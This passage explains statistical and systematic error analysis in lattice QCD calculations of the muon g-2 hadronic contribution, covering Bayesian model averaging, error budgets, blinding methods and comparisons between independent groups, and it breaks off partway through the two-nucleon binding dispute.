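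Renormalisation adds another line to the error budget. The electric current on the lattice has a slightly different strength from the real one, so the group multiplies it by a correction factor, Z. The several methods of determining Z agree only in the limit of zero lattice spacing. For the local current, two methods give 0.988 and 0.959 at a spacing of 0.15 fm, a gap of 3%, and 0.995 and 0.992 at 0.04 fm, a gap of 0.3%. The muon result contains Z squared, which doubles the relative error from Z. For the strange and charm quarks, the group fitted the data with both sets of factors, so that any difference remaining at zero spacing would show up in the spread between fits.

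The group adds separate corrections for electromagnetism and for the difference between the up and down quark masses, each with its own error. To correct for the mass difference, it calculated the muon quantity with pions of about 107 and 158 MeV, the masses a pion would have if it contained only up quarks or only down quarks. For the intermediate window, this correction is about 0.56 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.2% of the total.

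The group did not calculate the electromagnetic correction to this window. They compared estimates based on experimental data with other groups' lattice results, and entered 0.0 ± 0.2 in the same units. This error is a judgement, and at 0.09% of the complete result it is larger than the statistical error of 0.07%. Leaving it out of the budget would make the result look more precise without making it more accurate.

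### Weighting the fits

The remaining lines come from choices made in the extrapolations. One way to estimate them is to choose a preferred fit and take the full difference from the other acceptable fits as a systematic error. Jay and Neil (2020), in *Bayesian model averaging for analysis of lattice field theory results*, call this somewhat crude and often too conservative. They propose averaging over all the fits, with a weight for each one proportional to

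exp[−½(χ² + 2k + 2N_cut)]

where χ² is the chi-squared of the fit, k is its number of parameters and N_cut is the number of data points it leaves out. The group then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If it considers some fits more plausible than others before seeing the data, it also multiplies each weight by that prior probability.

The factor exp(−χ²/2) is proportional to the probability of the data if the fit is right. The other two terms correct a bias. Fitting adjusts the parameters partly to random scatter in the data, so χ² is lower than it would be against fresh data from the same source. With large samples, the correction is 2 per parameter.

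A dropped point carries the same penalty as a parameter because dropping points is equivalent to fitting them separately with a function that has one parameter per point. That function passes through all of them exactly, so it adds nothing to the chi-squared, but each of its N_cut parameters adds a penalty of 2. Without this term, a group could make any fit look good by dropping the points the curve misses.

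A full Bayesian weight would also depend on how wide a range the group allowed for each parameter before the fit. Lattice groups often choose these ranges for convenience, and an excessively wide one would distort the weights. Jay and Neil argue that this dependence disappears as the sample grows, and they leave it out.

With weights wᵢ, results Qᵢ and statistical errors σᵢ, the combined result and its variance are

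Q̄ = Σ wᵢQᵢ

σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(Qᵢ − Q̄)²

The first sum in σ² is the average statistical variance of the fits. The second measures how much the fits' results differ, which is the systematic error from the choice of fit.

### The total for the invented example

The invented example has three fits to values of Q at three lattice spacings, and the true continuum value is 1.200.

| Fit | χ² | k | N_cut | χ² + 2k + 2N_cut | Weight | Q at a = 0 |
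|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in a², all three points | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.51 | 1.1962 ± 0.0025 |
| Straight line in a², two finest points | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.24 | 1.1983 ± 0.0039 |
| Quadratic in a², all three points | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.24 | 1.2001 ± 0.0061 |

The average is 1.1977, with a statistical error of 0.0040 and a spread between the fits of 0.0016, so the total error is √(0.0040² + 0.0016²) = 0.0043. If Q has no other sources of error, the invented group would report 1.1977 ± 0.0043. The true value is about half an error from this result, compared with 1.5 errors from the result of the three-point line.

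The three-point line has the worst chi-squared and the worst answer, but it gets the largest weight because its chi-squared is only 0.5 higher while its penalty is 2 lower. Without the penalty terms, its weight would be 0.28 and the result would be 1.1984 ± 0.0048.

The average's error of 0.0043 may be too small. The quadratic fit alone has an error of 0.0061, and the average reduces this by giving three quarters of the weight to fits with no a⁴ term. A group that expects an a⁴ term could give the quadratic fit a higher prior probability, or report that fit's result alone.

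The weights also depend on the statistical errors. If the group had overlooked autocorrelation and used errors of 0.001 instead of 0.002, the chi-squared of the three-point line would be 2.0 and all three fits would have equal weights. The total error would be 0.0027, which is too small, and the average would also change.

### How the average can mislead

The penalty of 2 per parameter rests on the assumption that the fit can describe the true behaviour. Jay and Neil consider this reasonable in lattice work because theory supplies the functional forms. But these forms are infinite series that every fit must truncate, so the assumption holds only approximately.

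If the invented group had considered only the two straight lines, it would have reported 1.1969 ± 0.0032, one full error from the true value. More configurations would eventually make this worse. The chi-squared of the three-point line would grow until the line had no weight, while the two-point line would keep a chi-squared of zero, because a line can be drawn through any two points. The result would settle at 1.1983 while its error shrank towards zero. With the quadratic included, the quadratic and the two-point line would keep equal weights however many configurations were added, and the result would settle at about 1.1991 ± 0.0009. The spread between fits accounts for the a⁴ term only if at least one fit includes it.

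The preference for simple fits shows up in Jay and Neil's test, where they fitted polynomials of degree zero to five to noisy data generated from a known quadratic. The straight line received a weight of 0.33 and the correct quadratic 0.31, with most of the rest going to higher degrees. The average for the intercept was 1.849 ± 0.093, consistent with the true value of 1.80. The straight line did no harm because its intercept, 1.782 ± 0.039, was also close to the true value. A simple fit is dangerous when it describes the data well but extrapolates badly, like the three-point line in the invented example.

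The number of fits of each kind also affects the weights. If a group tries ten variations of one form and one of another, and all fit equally well, the first form gets ten times the weight. Bazavov and colleagues had this problem because their fits to the local current allowed several powers of α_s in the leading term, but their fits to the one-link current did not. They adjusted the prior probabilities so that the local fits, the one-link fits and the joint fits each started with the same total weight.

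They also published the average for each subset of their 640 light-quark fits, so readers can see which choices affect the result. Among the choices about the continuum fit, leaving out the finest lattice spacing or the two coarsest made the most difference.

For one small contribution to the short-time window, the group had only three lattice spacings, and the values did not rise or fall steadily with the spacing. So it took the midpoint between the two most extreme extrapolations instead of averaging, and used half the distance between them as the systematic error. The same rule would give 0.0020 in the invented example, compared with 0.0016 from the weighted spread. The rule needs no weights, but its result still depends on which fits the group tried.

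Neil and Sitison (2023), in *Improved information criteria for Bayesian model averaging in lattice field theory*, looked for better weights. They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a fit predicts new data than the true distribution would. Since the parameters of a fit are uncertain, there are several ways to define its prediction, and each gives a different formula for the weight:

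- The Bayesian Akaike information criterion (BAIC) uses the best-fit parameters. It has the same penalties as the 2020 formula and differs from it only in how it treats prior ranges on the parameters.
- The Bayesian predictive information criterion (BPIC) averages the logarithm of the probability of new data over all plausible parameter values.
- The posterior predictive information criterion (PPIC) averages the probability itself and then takes the logarithm.

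The three criteria agree when the sample is large. In smaller samples the BPIC favours simple fits more strongly, which can reduce the error bar but increase the bias, while the PPIC is less affected by noise. Neil and Sitison recommend the PPIC, or the BAIC where the PPIC is impractical to compute. They add that the BAIC is by far the simplest and often gives indistinguishable results. Bazavov and colleagues use the BAIC. All three criteria only rank the fits a group supplies, so a better criterion cannot make up for a missing fit form.

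### A published budget, line by line

Bazavov and colleagues calculated the up and down quarks' contribution to the intermediate window as 206.90 ± 0.63 in units of 10⁻¹⁰, with a five-line error budget. They fixed the analysis before unblinding the result. I calculated the last two columns from their numbers.

| Source | Error (10⁻¹⁰) | Error as % of the result | Share of the squared total |
|---|---|---|---|
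| Statistics | 0.14 | 0.07 | 5% |
| Continuum extrapolation | 0.37 | 0.18 | 34% |
| Box size and pion mass | 0.34 | 0.16 | 29% |
| Lattice spacing (scale setting) | 0.31 | 0.15 | 24% |
| Renormalisation | 0.18 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Total | 0.63 | 0.30 | 100% |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared individual errors. The continuum extrapolation error is the largest, but it is only slightly larger than each of the next two, and together the three make up 87% of the squared total. Removing the continuum error would reduce the total only to 0.51, while halving all three would reduce it to 0.37. Removing the statistical error would reduce it only to 0.62.

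*Light-quark connected intermediate-window contributions to the muon g-2 hadronic vacuum polarization* (Bazavov, Davies and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same calculation, gave 206.6 ± 1.0. Its statistical error was 0.19%, with between 2,600 and 9,600 configurations at each spacing. The newer calculation has a much smaller statistical error, although it uses only about a thousand configurations at most of the spacings. For each configuration, the group now computes exactly the part of the quarks' motion that belongs to the solutions of the quark equations with the smallest eigenvalues, up to 2,000 of them. It can average this part over the whole grid, which greatly reduces the noise.

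The continuum error fell from 0.34% to 0.18% over the same period, thanks to the second version of the electric current and the new ensemble at 0.04 fm. That ensemble has only 313 configurations for one current and 256 for the other, and the group plans to add more. More statistics would still help indirectly, because a noisy point at the finest spacing does little to constrain the extrapolation.

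The box-size error hardly changed between the two calculations. It comes mainly from disagreement among the models of pions in a box. The weights barely favour one model over another, probably because all the boxes are between 5.0 and 6.1 fm wide, so the data contain little information about how the result depends on box size. The group is analysing an ensemble with an 11 fm box at a lattice spacing of 0.09 fm, which will allow it to measure the effect directly.

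The scale error fell from 0.21% to 0.15% when the group switched to the Ω mass. Reducing it further would take more precise Ω masses on the ensembles, especially at 0.04 fm. The renormalisation error could also be improved at that spacing, where the factor for one of the two currents comes from a fit to the factors at coarser spacings. A direct calculation would probably help.

### Adding in quadrature

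Taking the square root of the sum of squares, which physicists call adding in quadrature, is correct for independent random errors. Some will be positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. If all five errors in the budget had their full size and the same sign, the total would be 1.34, more than twice the published 0.63. Five independent errors would all have the same sign only one time in sixteen, so 1.34 would usually be far too pessimistic.

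Systematic errors do not quite fit this reasoning. The error from the size of the box is a fixed but unknown number, and repeating the calculation in the same box would reproduce it. Its line in the budget describes how far a few models disagree, and that range need not contain the true value 68% of the time, as one standard deviation of a normal random error would. Quadrature also makes small errors easy to overlook. Adding an error a third the size of the largest raises the total of the two by only about 5%, so a group has little incentive to check whether the smaller error should have been three times bigger.

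The assumption that the errors are independent is also weak. It is plausible for the errors from the scale and the box size, which have little to do with each other, but less so when several parts of a result use the same method. The complete intermediate window, for example, is the sum of the light-quark part, strange and charm parts, and several small corrections. Three of these terms use the same models of pions in a box, so a flaw in the models would shift all three.

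Bazavov and colleagues treat the box-size errors in the three terms as fully correlated, which they describe as conservative. The errors are 0.34, 0.09 and 0.03, so they add up to 0.46, whereas adding them in quadrature would give 0.35. The group mostly treats the choice of continuum fit as independent from one term to the next. This difference is the main reason the box-size error in the complete window, at 0.22%, is larger than the continuum error, at 0.18%, although it is smaller in the light-quark part alone. The total for the complete window is 236.45 ± 0.85, an error of 0.36%.

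## Blinding the analysis

Every line of an error budget depends on decisions, such as which fits to include, which lattice spacings to drop and when to stop checking the code. Analysts who know what answer to expect can bias these decisions towards it without noticing. Suppose a group's first result is three standard errors below the expected value. The group looks for mistakes and fixes two bugs, each of which brings the result closer. The result now agrees with expectations, so they stop looking. Both fixes were correct, but a third bug, which pushes the result up, is still in the code. If the first result had agreed with expectations, they might not have found the other two either.

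To prevent this, groups keep their analyses blind until they have fixed the procedure. Experimental physicists did this long before lattice groups. Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman's review *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005) describes an early case from the 1930s. Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his answer depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to set the angle near 340 degrees but not to tell him the exact value, and he measured it only after finishing the rest of the analysis. Klein and Roodman could point only to circumstantial evidence that expectations had biased earlier measurements, but by 2005 particle physicists were using blind analysis widely.

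In lattice QCD, the strongest reason for blinding came from the muon calculations. In *An update of Euclidean windows of the hadronic vacuum polarization* (Blum, Boyle and colleagues, 2023), the RBC and UKQCD collaborations updated their 2018 result for the intermediate window. Physicists can also calculate this window from measurements of electron–positron collisions, and that value differed from BMW's 2020 lattice result by 3.7 times the combined error. The update would have supported the collision data if the value fell, or BMW if it rose. All the analysts knew both numbers, so the collaborations considered it crucial to work blind.

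### The steps in order

A full blinding procedure has seven steps:

1. One person alters the data, or some later ingredient of the calculation, using hidden random numbers. Each analysis group gets its own version.
2. The groups analyse their versions separately, without discussing methods or results.
3. Each group settles on a procedure and an error budget.
4. In relative unblinding, the groups make their hidden results comparable with each other and look for the causes of any differences. Nobody knows the true value yet.
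5. The collaboration agrees on a final procedure and freezes it.
6. In absolute unblinding, the collaboration removes the blind and runs the frozen procedure on the true data.
7. It publishes the result without further changes.

In 2023, Blum and colleagues followed all of these. One author applied the blind with a program that generated the random numbers from a seed, so even this author saw only the seed. Five groups with no members in common received the blinded correlation functions and a list of the ensembles with their spacings and masses.

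Other groups use a shorter blinding procedure. For their 2024 muon calculation, Bazavov and colleagues had at least two people cross-check the methods and code. Once all the individual analyses were complete, they froze them, removed the blinds and reran the scripts.

### What a constant factor leaves visible

The simplest blind multiplies the result by one unknown factor. In their 2023 calculation, Bazavov and colleagues drew this factor at random between 0.7 and 1.3. Each observable had its own factor, so the group could unblind the intermediate window while still working on other parts of the muon calculation.

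Suppose that the true values depend on the lattice spacing as Q(a) = Q₀(1 + c₁a² + c₂a⁴), and that the analysts receive bQ(a), with the same unknown b at every spacing. Then

bQ(a) = (bQ₀)(1 + c₁a² + c₂a⁴).

The blind changes the continuum limit from Q₀ to bQ₀ but does not change c₁ or c₂, so the extrapolation keeps the same shape. It also multiplies the errors by b. With b = 1.15, for example, 206.90 ± 0.63 becomes 237.9 ± 0.72, and the relative error is 0.30% in both cases. Chi-squared does not change either, because the distance between a data point and the fitted curve scales by the same factor as the error on the point, so the weights in a model average also stay the same.

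The analysts can do the whole extrapolation, build the error budget and average the fits without knowing the blinding factor b, and removing it at the end only rescales the result.

However, the analysts can see which way each decision moves the result. If leaving out the coarsest spacing raises the blinded value by 0.2%, it raises the true value by 0.2%. But they cannot see whether the result is getting closer to the number they expect. The collision data and the lattice results for the intermediate window differed by a little under 3%, and a blinding factor between 0.7 and 1.3 hides a difference of that size. Someone who hoped for a high value could still favour the choices that raise it, but would not know when the result had reached the value they wanted.

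A constant blinding factor also leaves energies such as E₀ unchanged, because it multiplies only the coefficients in the correlation function, such as A₀. Blum, Boyle and colleagues (2024) used this in *The long-distance window of the hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2*. Four of their five groups did a full blinded analysis. The fifth cross-checked quantities that the blinding factor does not affect, such as the energies of individual states and the ratio between the full correlation function and a version rebuilt from its lowest few states.

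### Data that analysts have already seen

A constant blinding factor does not work when the analysts have already seen some of the data. If a group publishes its value at one lattice spacing and later includes the same data in a blinded analysis, anyone can recover the factor by dividing the blinded value at that spacing by the published one.

Bazavov and colleagues had this problem in 2023 because they reused their 0.15 fm data from a 2019 calculation. They added a random offset of at most one standard deviation, in either direction, to the 0.15 fm result. The 2024 calculation used the same kind of offset where it reused old data. An offset this small gives weak protection, because if the multiplying factor is the same at all spacings, someone could still recover it to about the statistical precision of the old result.

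Blum and colleagues had already shared data at two of their three spacings, so they used a factor that varied with the spacing:

C_blind(t) = (b₀ + b₁a² + b₂a⁴) C(t).

C(t) is the true correlation function. The program drew b₀ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and b₁ and b₂ from flat distributions limited so that b₁a² was at most 0.05 and b₂a⁴ at most 0.0025 at the coarsest spacing of 0.114 fm. Each group had its own b₀, b₁ and b₂. The collaboration chose three parameters because old data at two spacings give only two equations, which are not enough to determine three unknowns.

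The protection is weaker than the counting suggests because the third number is so small. An analyst with the old data can work out the factor at 0.114 and 0.084 fm and extrapolate linearly in a² to a = 0. This gives b₀ minus 0.54 times the a⁴ term at the coarsest spacing. Since that term is at most 0.0025, the analyst would know b₀ to within 0.0014, or 0.14%, if the old data were precise enough. The final result for the light quarks had a total error of 0.30%, so this would have almost completely unblinded it.

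Nobody could do this by accident, though, and the collaboration only wanted to prevent accidents. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that a determined member could also compute the unblinded correlation function directly from the configurations. They suggest that a blind is good enough if it protects "everybody acting in good faith" from psychological bias.

The variable factor also made the result harder to optimise. The b₁ and b₂ terms look like errors from the lattice spacing, and a fit without an a⁴ term does not remove the b₂ part. The collaboration estimates that this caused relative shifts of up to about 0.0025 in the groups' results. These shifts were small compared with the errors the individual groups quoted, but the final result's continuum error was only about 0.0020. The groups therefore had to choose and freeze their procedure using data with an artificial distortion about as large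 as the error they were trying to control.

Adding further terms for finer spacings would not help much, because a⁶ and higher terms have less and less effect there. Blum and colleagues said in 2023 that they might use only constant factors in future. In 2024 they gave each group a single factor, which a script generated from the group's name and applied to every local current in the correlation function.

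### Altered kernels and shifted correlation functions

Djukanovic and colleagues blinded their analysis by changing the formula that turns the data into the muon result, leaving the data unchanged. The result is an integral over time of the correlation function multiplied by a known function, the kernel, which depends on the muon's mass. One member of the group made five altered kernels and gave them to two analysts. Nobody in the group knew their parameters, and nobody used the true kernel during the analysis.

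Each of the five altered kernels multiplies the continuum limit by a hidden factor within 6% of 1. It also adds an artificial dependence on the lattice spacing a, partly by making the muon's mass depend on a. In one kernel, the muon is 1.8% too light at a = 0.085 fm and 0.4% too light at a = 0.039 fm. The artificial dependence disappears at a = 0, so all five results must agree there once the group has removed the hidden factors.

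The blinding therefore also tests the extrapolation. The five kernels use the same correlation functions but approach the continuum differently, so a procedure that extrapolates badly would probably give five different answers. Before using the method, the group tried it on synthetic data with another five kernels and recovered the value it had put in.

Artificial spacing errors are probably less of a problem here than they were for Blum and colleagues in 2023. Djukanovic and colleagues froze a model average whose weights adjust when the true kernel replaces the altered ones. Blum and colleagues chose a short list of fits by hand, based on data that contained these errors.

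*The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (Alexandrou, Bacchio and colleagues, 2026) uses an additive blind, which adds a time-dependent shift to the light-quark correlation function, the most important input to the calculation. Multiplying the correlation function by a constant would leave its decay rate visible, whereas a time-dependent shift can change its shape. The shifted function must still look plausible, because a true correlation function of this kind is a sum of decaying terms with positive coefficients, and analysts would notice a departure from that form.

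Blinds for small corrections can also be additive. In 2024, Bazavov and colleagues calculated the correction for the difference between the up and down quark masses as a ratio to the main light-quark term. A blinding factor common to both would cancel in the ratio, so they added a random number between −2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the larger part of the correction. The whole correction to the intermediate window is less than a third of the largest possible offset, so the offset could hide even the correction's sign.

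| Calculation | What the blind changes | What it hides | What the analysts can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazavov and colleagues, 2023 | Multiplies each observable by one factor (0.7 to 1.3) and adds an offset to reused data | The size of the result | Relative errors and the shape of the extrapolation |
| Bazavov and colleagues, 2024 | Multiplies the renormalisation factor by a number from 0.8 to 1.2, and so the result by 0.64 to 1.44; adds offsets to reused data and to one correction | The size of the result, and possibly the sign of the correction | Relative errors and the shape of the extrapolation |
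| Blum and colleagues, 2023 | Multiplies the correlation function by a factor that depends on the spacing | The size of the result and the true slope of the extrapolation | Energies, and how the correlation decays with time |
| Blum and colleagues, 2024 | Multiplies each local current by one factor per group | The size of the result | Energies and many ratios |
| Djukanovic and colleagues, 2024 | Replaces the kernel with five altered ones | The size of the result and the true slope of the extrapolation | The correlation function itself |
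| Alexandrou and colleagues, 2026 | Adds a time-dependent shift to the light-quark correlation function | The size of the result and the true shape of this correlation function | Parts of the result that do not use this correlation function |

Groups also differ in where they apply the blind. Blum and colleagues altered the data files, so they had to distribute new ones at the end. In the 2024 calculation by Bazavov and colleagues, a flag in the analysis software switches the blind on and off. The stored data never change, so the group cannot leave part of the blind in by mistake, but any member who can run the software can presumably also change the flag.

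### What relative unblinding turned up

In 2023, the five RBC/UKQCD groups compared their results in pairs. The groups in each pair exchanged blinded data, and one ran its unmodified analysis on the other's. The two groups' results for that data then contained the same hidden factor, so any difference had to come from the methods.

The methods differed considerably, probably because the groups worked independently. One group fitted all the ensembles at once with a single formula that had terms for the lattice spacing, the box size, the quark masses and several smaller effects. Another first shifted its data to a common set of masses and a common volume, and then extrapolated in the lattice spacing. Two groups used theoretical formulas for the effect of the box size, while the other three estimated at least part of it from two coarse ensembles that differ only in size. The groups still found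 consistent statistical errors, and all the results agreed within their total errors.

The comparison was still useful, because the groups had noticed different problems in the data. Three of their four main findings were about the electric current. The collaboration had computed the correlation function in two ways. One version used local currents at both ends, and the other used a local current at one end and a "conserved" current, which involves neighbouring grid points, at the other. The version with two local currents had much larger errors from the lattice spacing, about twice the size of those in the other version according to a calculation in lattice perturbation theory. In the short-time window, where the data were good enough to determine the a⁴ term, that term was also much larger for the two local currents. One of the groups had already dropped a straight-line fit to the version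 with two local currents because the fit was poor at the coarsest spacing.

The fourth finding was that the continuum result depended noticeably on how the groups applied the volume correction. The finest ensemble was in a box of 7.0 fm, while the other two were in boxes of about 5.4 fm, so an error in the correction shifts the finest point relative to the others. In the extrapolation, this shift can look like an effect of the lattice spacing.

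The collaboration used these findings to write the final procedure before it knew the true value. Fits to the version with two local currents would always include an a⁴ term, and the volume correction would come from a theoretical formula instead of a fit to the two coarse ensembles. The procedure combined two ways of renormalising the current, two ways of writing the kernel on the lattice and two forms of the a² term, which gave eight fits. The central value was the midpoint between the highest and lowest results, and the continuum error was half the distance between them.

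The groups are no longer independent after relative unblinding, because they discuss their methods and adopt a common procedure. Any later agreement between their results is therefore not independent evidence that the results are correct. The useful evidence is how well they agreed at the first comparison, so it helps that Blum and colleagues published each group's result alongside the final one.

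For the 2024 calculation, pairs of groups in the collaboration again met, and each pair removed the relative factor only after closely examining both methods. The results were in good agreement before the absolute unblinding, and the collaboration identified the reasons for the remaining differences. For example, one group had taken the continuum limit using only ensembles at the physical pion mass.

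Djukanovic and colleagues had two analysts and one procedure, so their relative unblinding compared kernels instead of groups. They waited until that procedure worked satisfactorily for all five kernels. Then, at a collaboration meeting, they looked up the factors that put the other four kernels on the same scale as the first. The five continuum results agreed, so they looked up the last factor.

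### Changes after unblinding

Most of these groups report changing nothing after they saw the true value. The five RBC/UKQCD groups reran their 2023 analyses on the true data without modification. Their individual results moved slightly because the artificial spacing errors were gone, but the combined result in the paper is the one the collaboration had presented at a workshop in 2022. The collaboration's light-quark result was about two standard errors above its 2018 value, and it traced most of the change to the better continuum extrapolation. Repeating the old extrapolation with the same two data points gave a result consistent with the old one. In 2024, the collaboration removed the blind in a joint meeting on 19 July and presented the result at that year's lattice conference, and the paper gives the same numbers. Djukanovic and colleagues also applied their procedure to the true kernel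 without modification.

In 2023, Bazavov and colleagues made one change after unblinding. They realised that they had taken the renormalisation factor for their finest ensemble, at 0.06 fm, from the preprint of another paper, and that the published value differed by about 0.1%. They replaced the number and kept the procedure frozen. Since the factor enters the result squared, this changed the result at that spacing by about 0.2%, less than half of the 0.48% total error.

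When a number's own source has corrected it, using the corrected version is clearly right. But a group may be more likely to look for such a mistake when the unblinded result is surprising, which brings back the bias that blinding is meant to prevent. Although readers cannot check what prompted the search, the group said what it changed and by how much, so they can see that the correction had only a modest effect and did not involve a new choice of fit.

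### What blinding cannot catch

Blinding hides a new result from analysts, but they may already know a lot from earlier calculations. BMW's analysts knew its published 2020 values when they chose the procedures for its 2024 muon calculation. The RBC/UKQCD groups likewise knew their own 2018 result and that it came from a fit to only two points. Blinding by a constant factor still lets such a group compare the new data with each other and see which choices raise the result, and the group may remember what similar choices did last time.

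The blind usually covers only part of the published number. In 2023, Blum and colleagues blinded the main light-quark contribution, which is almost 90% of the intermediate window. For the other contributions, including those from strange quarks, charm quarks and electromagnetism, they used their 2018 results. In 2024, Bazavov and colleagues based their electromagnetic correction partly on other lattice groups' results, and a group cannot be blind to published numbers it uses as inputs.

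Blinding also does not expose a mistake that all the analysts share. The five RBC/UKQCD groups worked from the same configurations and correlation functions, so an error in either would have shifted all five results together, and the groups would still have agreed. To guard against one such error, the collaboration had two separate sets of authors determine the lattice spacings and masses in different ways, and their results were consistent.

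Bazavov and colleagues later found a mistake of this kind in their own 2019 calculation, where a bug in a data-processing script affected about 5% of the correlation functions at 0.06 fm. Multiplying the final result by a random number would not have made the bug easier to find, and analysts who started from the same processed files would all have had the same error.

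## Checking results between independent groups

Another group may find a mistake that a collaboration has missed, but not if both use the same faulty data. Lattice groups share inputs to varying degrees, and the inputs they share determine which errors a comparison can expose.

### Degrees of independence

The weakest comparison is between analysts who start from the same correlation functions, as the five RBC/UKQCD groups did. It can expose a poor choice of fit range, a bad continuum extrapolation or a bug in one group's analysis code, but not errors made earlier in the calculation.

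Results from the same data should also differ by much less than their individual error bars, because they share statistical fluctuations. Suppose two analyses each have a statistical error of 0.5 and their results have a correlation of 0.9. The error on their difference is 0.5 × √(2 × 0.1) = 0.22. A difference of 0.4 is then 1.8 times its error, even though it is smaller than either quoted error.

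Groups can also share configurations but compute their own correlation functions, often with a different action for the valence quarks. Valence quarks are a hadron's permanent quarks, which the operators in the correlation function create and remove. *Quantum fluctuations of quarks and gluons in nuclei* (Wagman, 2025) describes a calculation that used improved Wilson valence quarks on configurations from the MILC collaboration, whose sea quarks are staggered. Comparing it with a calculation that uses staggered quarks throughout, on the same configurations, would test the valence action and the code for the correlation functions, but not the sea quarks or the sampling of the gluon fields.

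Groups that generate their own ensembles with the same action have independent statistical fluctuations, and usually different box sizes and quark masses, so their results may disagree if one group has sampled badly or underestimated the effect of its finite box size. But at the same lattice spacing their results have the same discretisation error, so both could be 2% off at 0.09 fm and still agree. Only groups with different actions can properly test each other's continuum extrapolations.

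| What the groups share | Errors a comparison can expose | Errors it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation functions | Fit choices, bugs in the analysis code | Faulty correlation functions, unlucky statistics, anything to do with the action |
| Configurations | The above, plus faulty correlation functions and errors from the valence action | Poor sampling, errors from the sea quarks |
| Action | The above, plus poor sampling, wrong quark masses and effects of the box | Errors common to everyone who uses that action |
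| Only QCD and the experimental inputs | Most errors, including bad continuum extrapolations | Wrong inputs, and flaws in a method that all the groups use |

The last entry in the table turned out to be important. Groups with different actions and ensembles can still use the same theory to correct for the finite size of the box, or the same kind of operator to create a particle.

### Intermediate benchmarks

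Even fully independent groups may learn little by comparing final results if the errors are large. Around 2020, most lattice results for the contribution of quarks and gluons to the muon's magnetism had errors of 2% or more. BMW's more precise 2020 result differed by about 2% from the value based on electron–positron collisions, so the other lattice results were too imprecise to show which was right.

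A final result also combines several sources of error. At short times most of the error comes from the lattice spacing, and at long times it comes from noise and the size of the box. If two groups disagree on the total, they can't tell from that number alone where the problem is. Even agreement may be due to two errors cancelling in one of the calculations.

Window quantities separate these problems. In 2018, RBC and UKQCD defined the intermediate window by inserting an extra weight into the integral of the correlation function C(t) times the kernel K(t):

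a_W = ∫ dt K(t) C(t) [Θ(t, 0.4) − Θ(t, 1.0)]

Θ(t, t′) = ½ [1 + tanh((t − t′)/0.15)]

with all times in fm. The weight in square brackets is 0.5 at 0.4 and 1.0 fm, 0.96 in the middle, and about two millionths at 2 fm. The edges are smooth because a sharp cut would fall between grid points and cause errors of its own.

The intermediate window makes up about a third of the total. It leaves out the shortest and longest times, so groups can calculate it to better than 1% and compare their results directly.

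Most of the light-quark part of the window comes from diagrams in which one quark line connects the two currents. Five collaborations with large independent programmes have published values for this part: BMW, RBC/UKQCD, the collaboration of Bazavov and colleagues, the Mainz group (which includes Djukanovic and colleagues), and the Extended Twisted Mass Collaboration (ETMC). ETMC uses Wilson's action with an altered mass term that removes the linear error.

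| Group and year of the calculation | Type of quark action | Light-quark intermediate window (10⁻¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| BMW, 2020 | staggered | 207.3 ± 1.4 |
| Mainz, 2022 | improved Wilson | 207.0 ± 1.5 |
| ETMC, 2022 | twisted-mass Wilson | 206.5 ± 1.3 |
| RBC/UKQCD, 2023 | domain-wall | 206.4 ± 0.6 |
| Bazavov and colleagues, 2024 | staggered | 206.9 ± 0.6 |

The lattice values span 0.9, or 0.4% of the result, and come from four kinds of quark action. A serious mistake in one group's continuum extrapolation would probably make its value stand out. The 3% gap between lattice QCD and the collision data is therefore unlikely to come from a single group's mistake.

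The five values agree more closely than their stated errors would predict. The chi-squared around their weighted average is about 0.7 for four degrees of freedom, and independent errors of the stated size would give a value this low less than 5% of the time. Some groups may have overestimated their systematic errors. The later groups also knew the earlier results, although RBC/UKQCD and Bazavov and colleagues blinded their analyses.

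This agreement does not extend to the other two thirds of the total, most of which comes from longer times. Corrections for the finite size of the box are much larger there, and several groups calculate them with similar theories of pions. Groups have since adopted common definitions of short- and long-distance windows, and they compare each window separately.

In 2025 the lattice physicist Tobias Tsang proposed similar benchmarks for b-quark physics, where groups disagree about how readily B mesons decay into lighter mesons. Their final results depend on extrapolations in the heavy-quark mass, the pion mass and the momentum, which each group combines differently.

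A useful benchmark would remove some of those steps. For instance, groups could all calculate the decay constant of an invented meson whose heavy quark has twice the charm mass, a mass that several of them can simulate directly. They could also compare a form factor at one fixed momentum where they all have data. If the groups agreed on such a number and still disagreed on the B meson, the cause would probably be the extrapolation in the heavy-quark mass or the momentum. No experiment could check the invented meson, but the purpose is only to compare the calculations.

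### The two-nucleon dispute

Lattice groups disagreed for more than a decade about whether two nucleons (protons or neutrons) bind when the quarks are heavier than in nature. In nature, a proton and a neutron form a deuteron, with a binding energy of 2.2 MeV, and two neutrons just fail to bind. Groups usually start with heavier quarks because the noise then grows more slowly, but they can't check those results against experiment.

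Starting around 2011, several groups, including NPLQCD, CalLat and a Japanese group led by Takeshi Yamazaki, reported that both pairs bind at pion masses between about 300 and 800 MeV. At the heaviest masses, the binding was much deeper than that of the real deuteron. HAL QCD used a different method and found no binding.

The groups that found binding calculated the energy of two nucleons in a box. Martin Lüscher's formula converts the difference between this energy and that of two separate nucleons into information about how the nucleons scatter, which shows whether they bind. HAL QCD instead derives a potential from how the correlation function depends on the distance between the nucleons, then solves the Schrödinger equation with that potential.

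Bulava, Clark and colleagues (2026) recall in *Di-nucleons do not form bound states at heavy pion mass* that physicists at first blamed the disagreement on uncontrolled errors in HAL QCD's method. HAL QCD raised serious concerns about the energies the other groups had extracted.

### How a false plateau arises

The energy of two interacting nucleons differs from that of two separate nucleons by only about 0.1%, so a small error in the energy can change whether a calculation finds a bound state. To find the energy, a group looks for a plateau, a range of times over which the effective energy (the decay rate of the correlation function) stays constant.

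Before the plateau, higher-energy states still contribute, and this excited-state contamination fades at a rate set by the energy gap to the next state. For a single nucleon the gap is roughly two pion masses, and the contamination is small after 1 or 2 fm. For two nucleons in a box the gap is much smaller, because in the next state the nucleons move in opposite directions with the smallest momentum the box allows, 2π/L. This gap is about (2π/L)²/M, where L is the width of the box and M is the nucleon mass, or about 55 MeV in the 4.1 fm box that Bulava and colleagues used.

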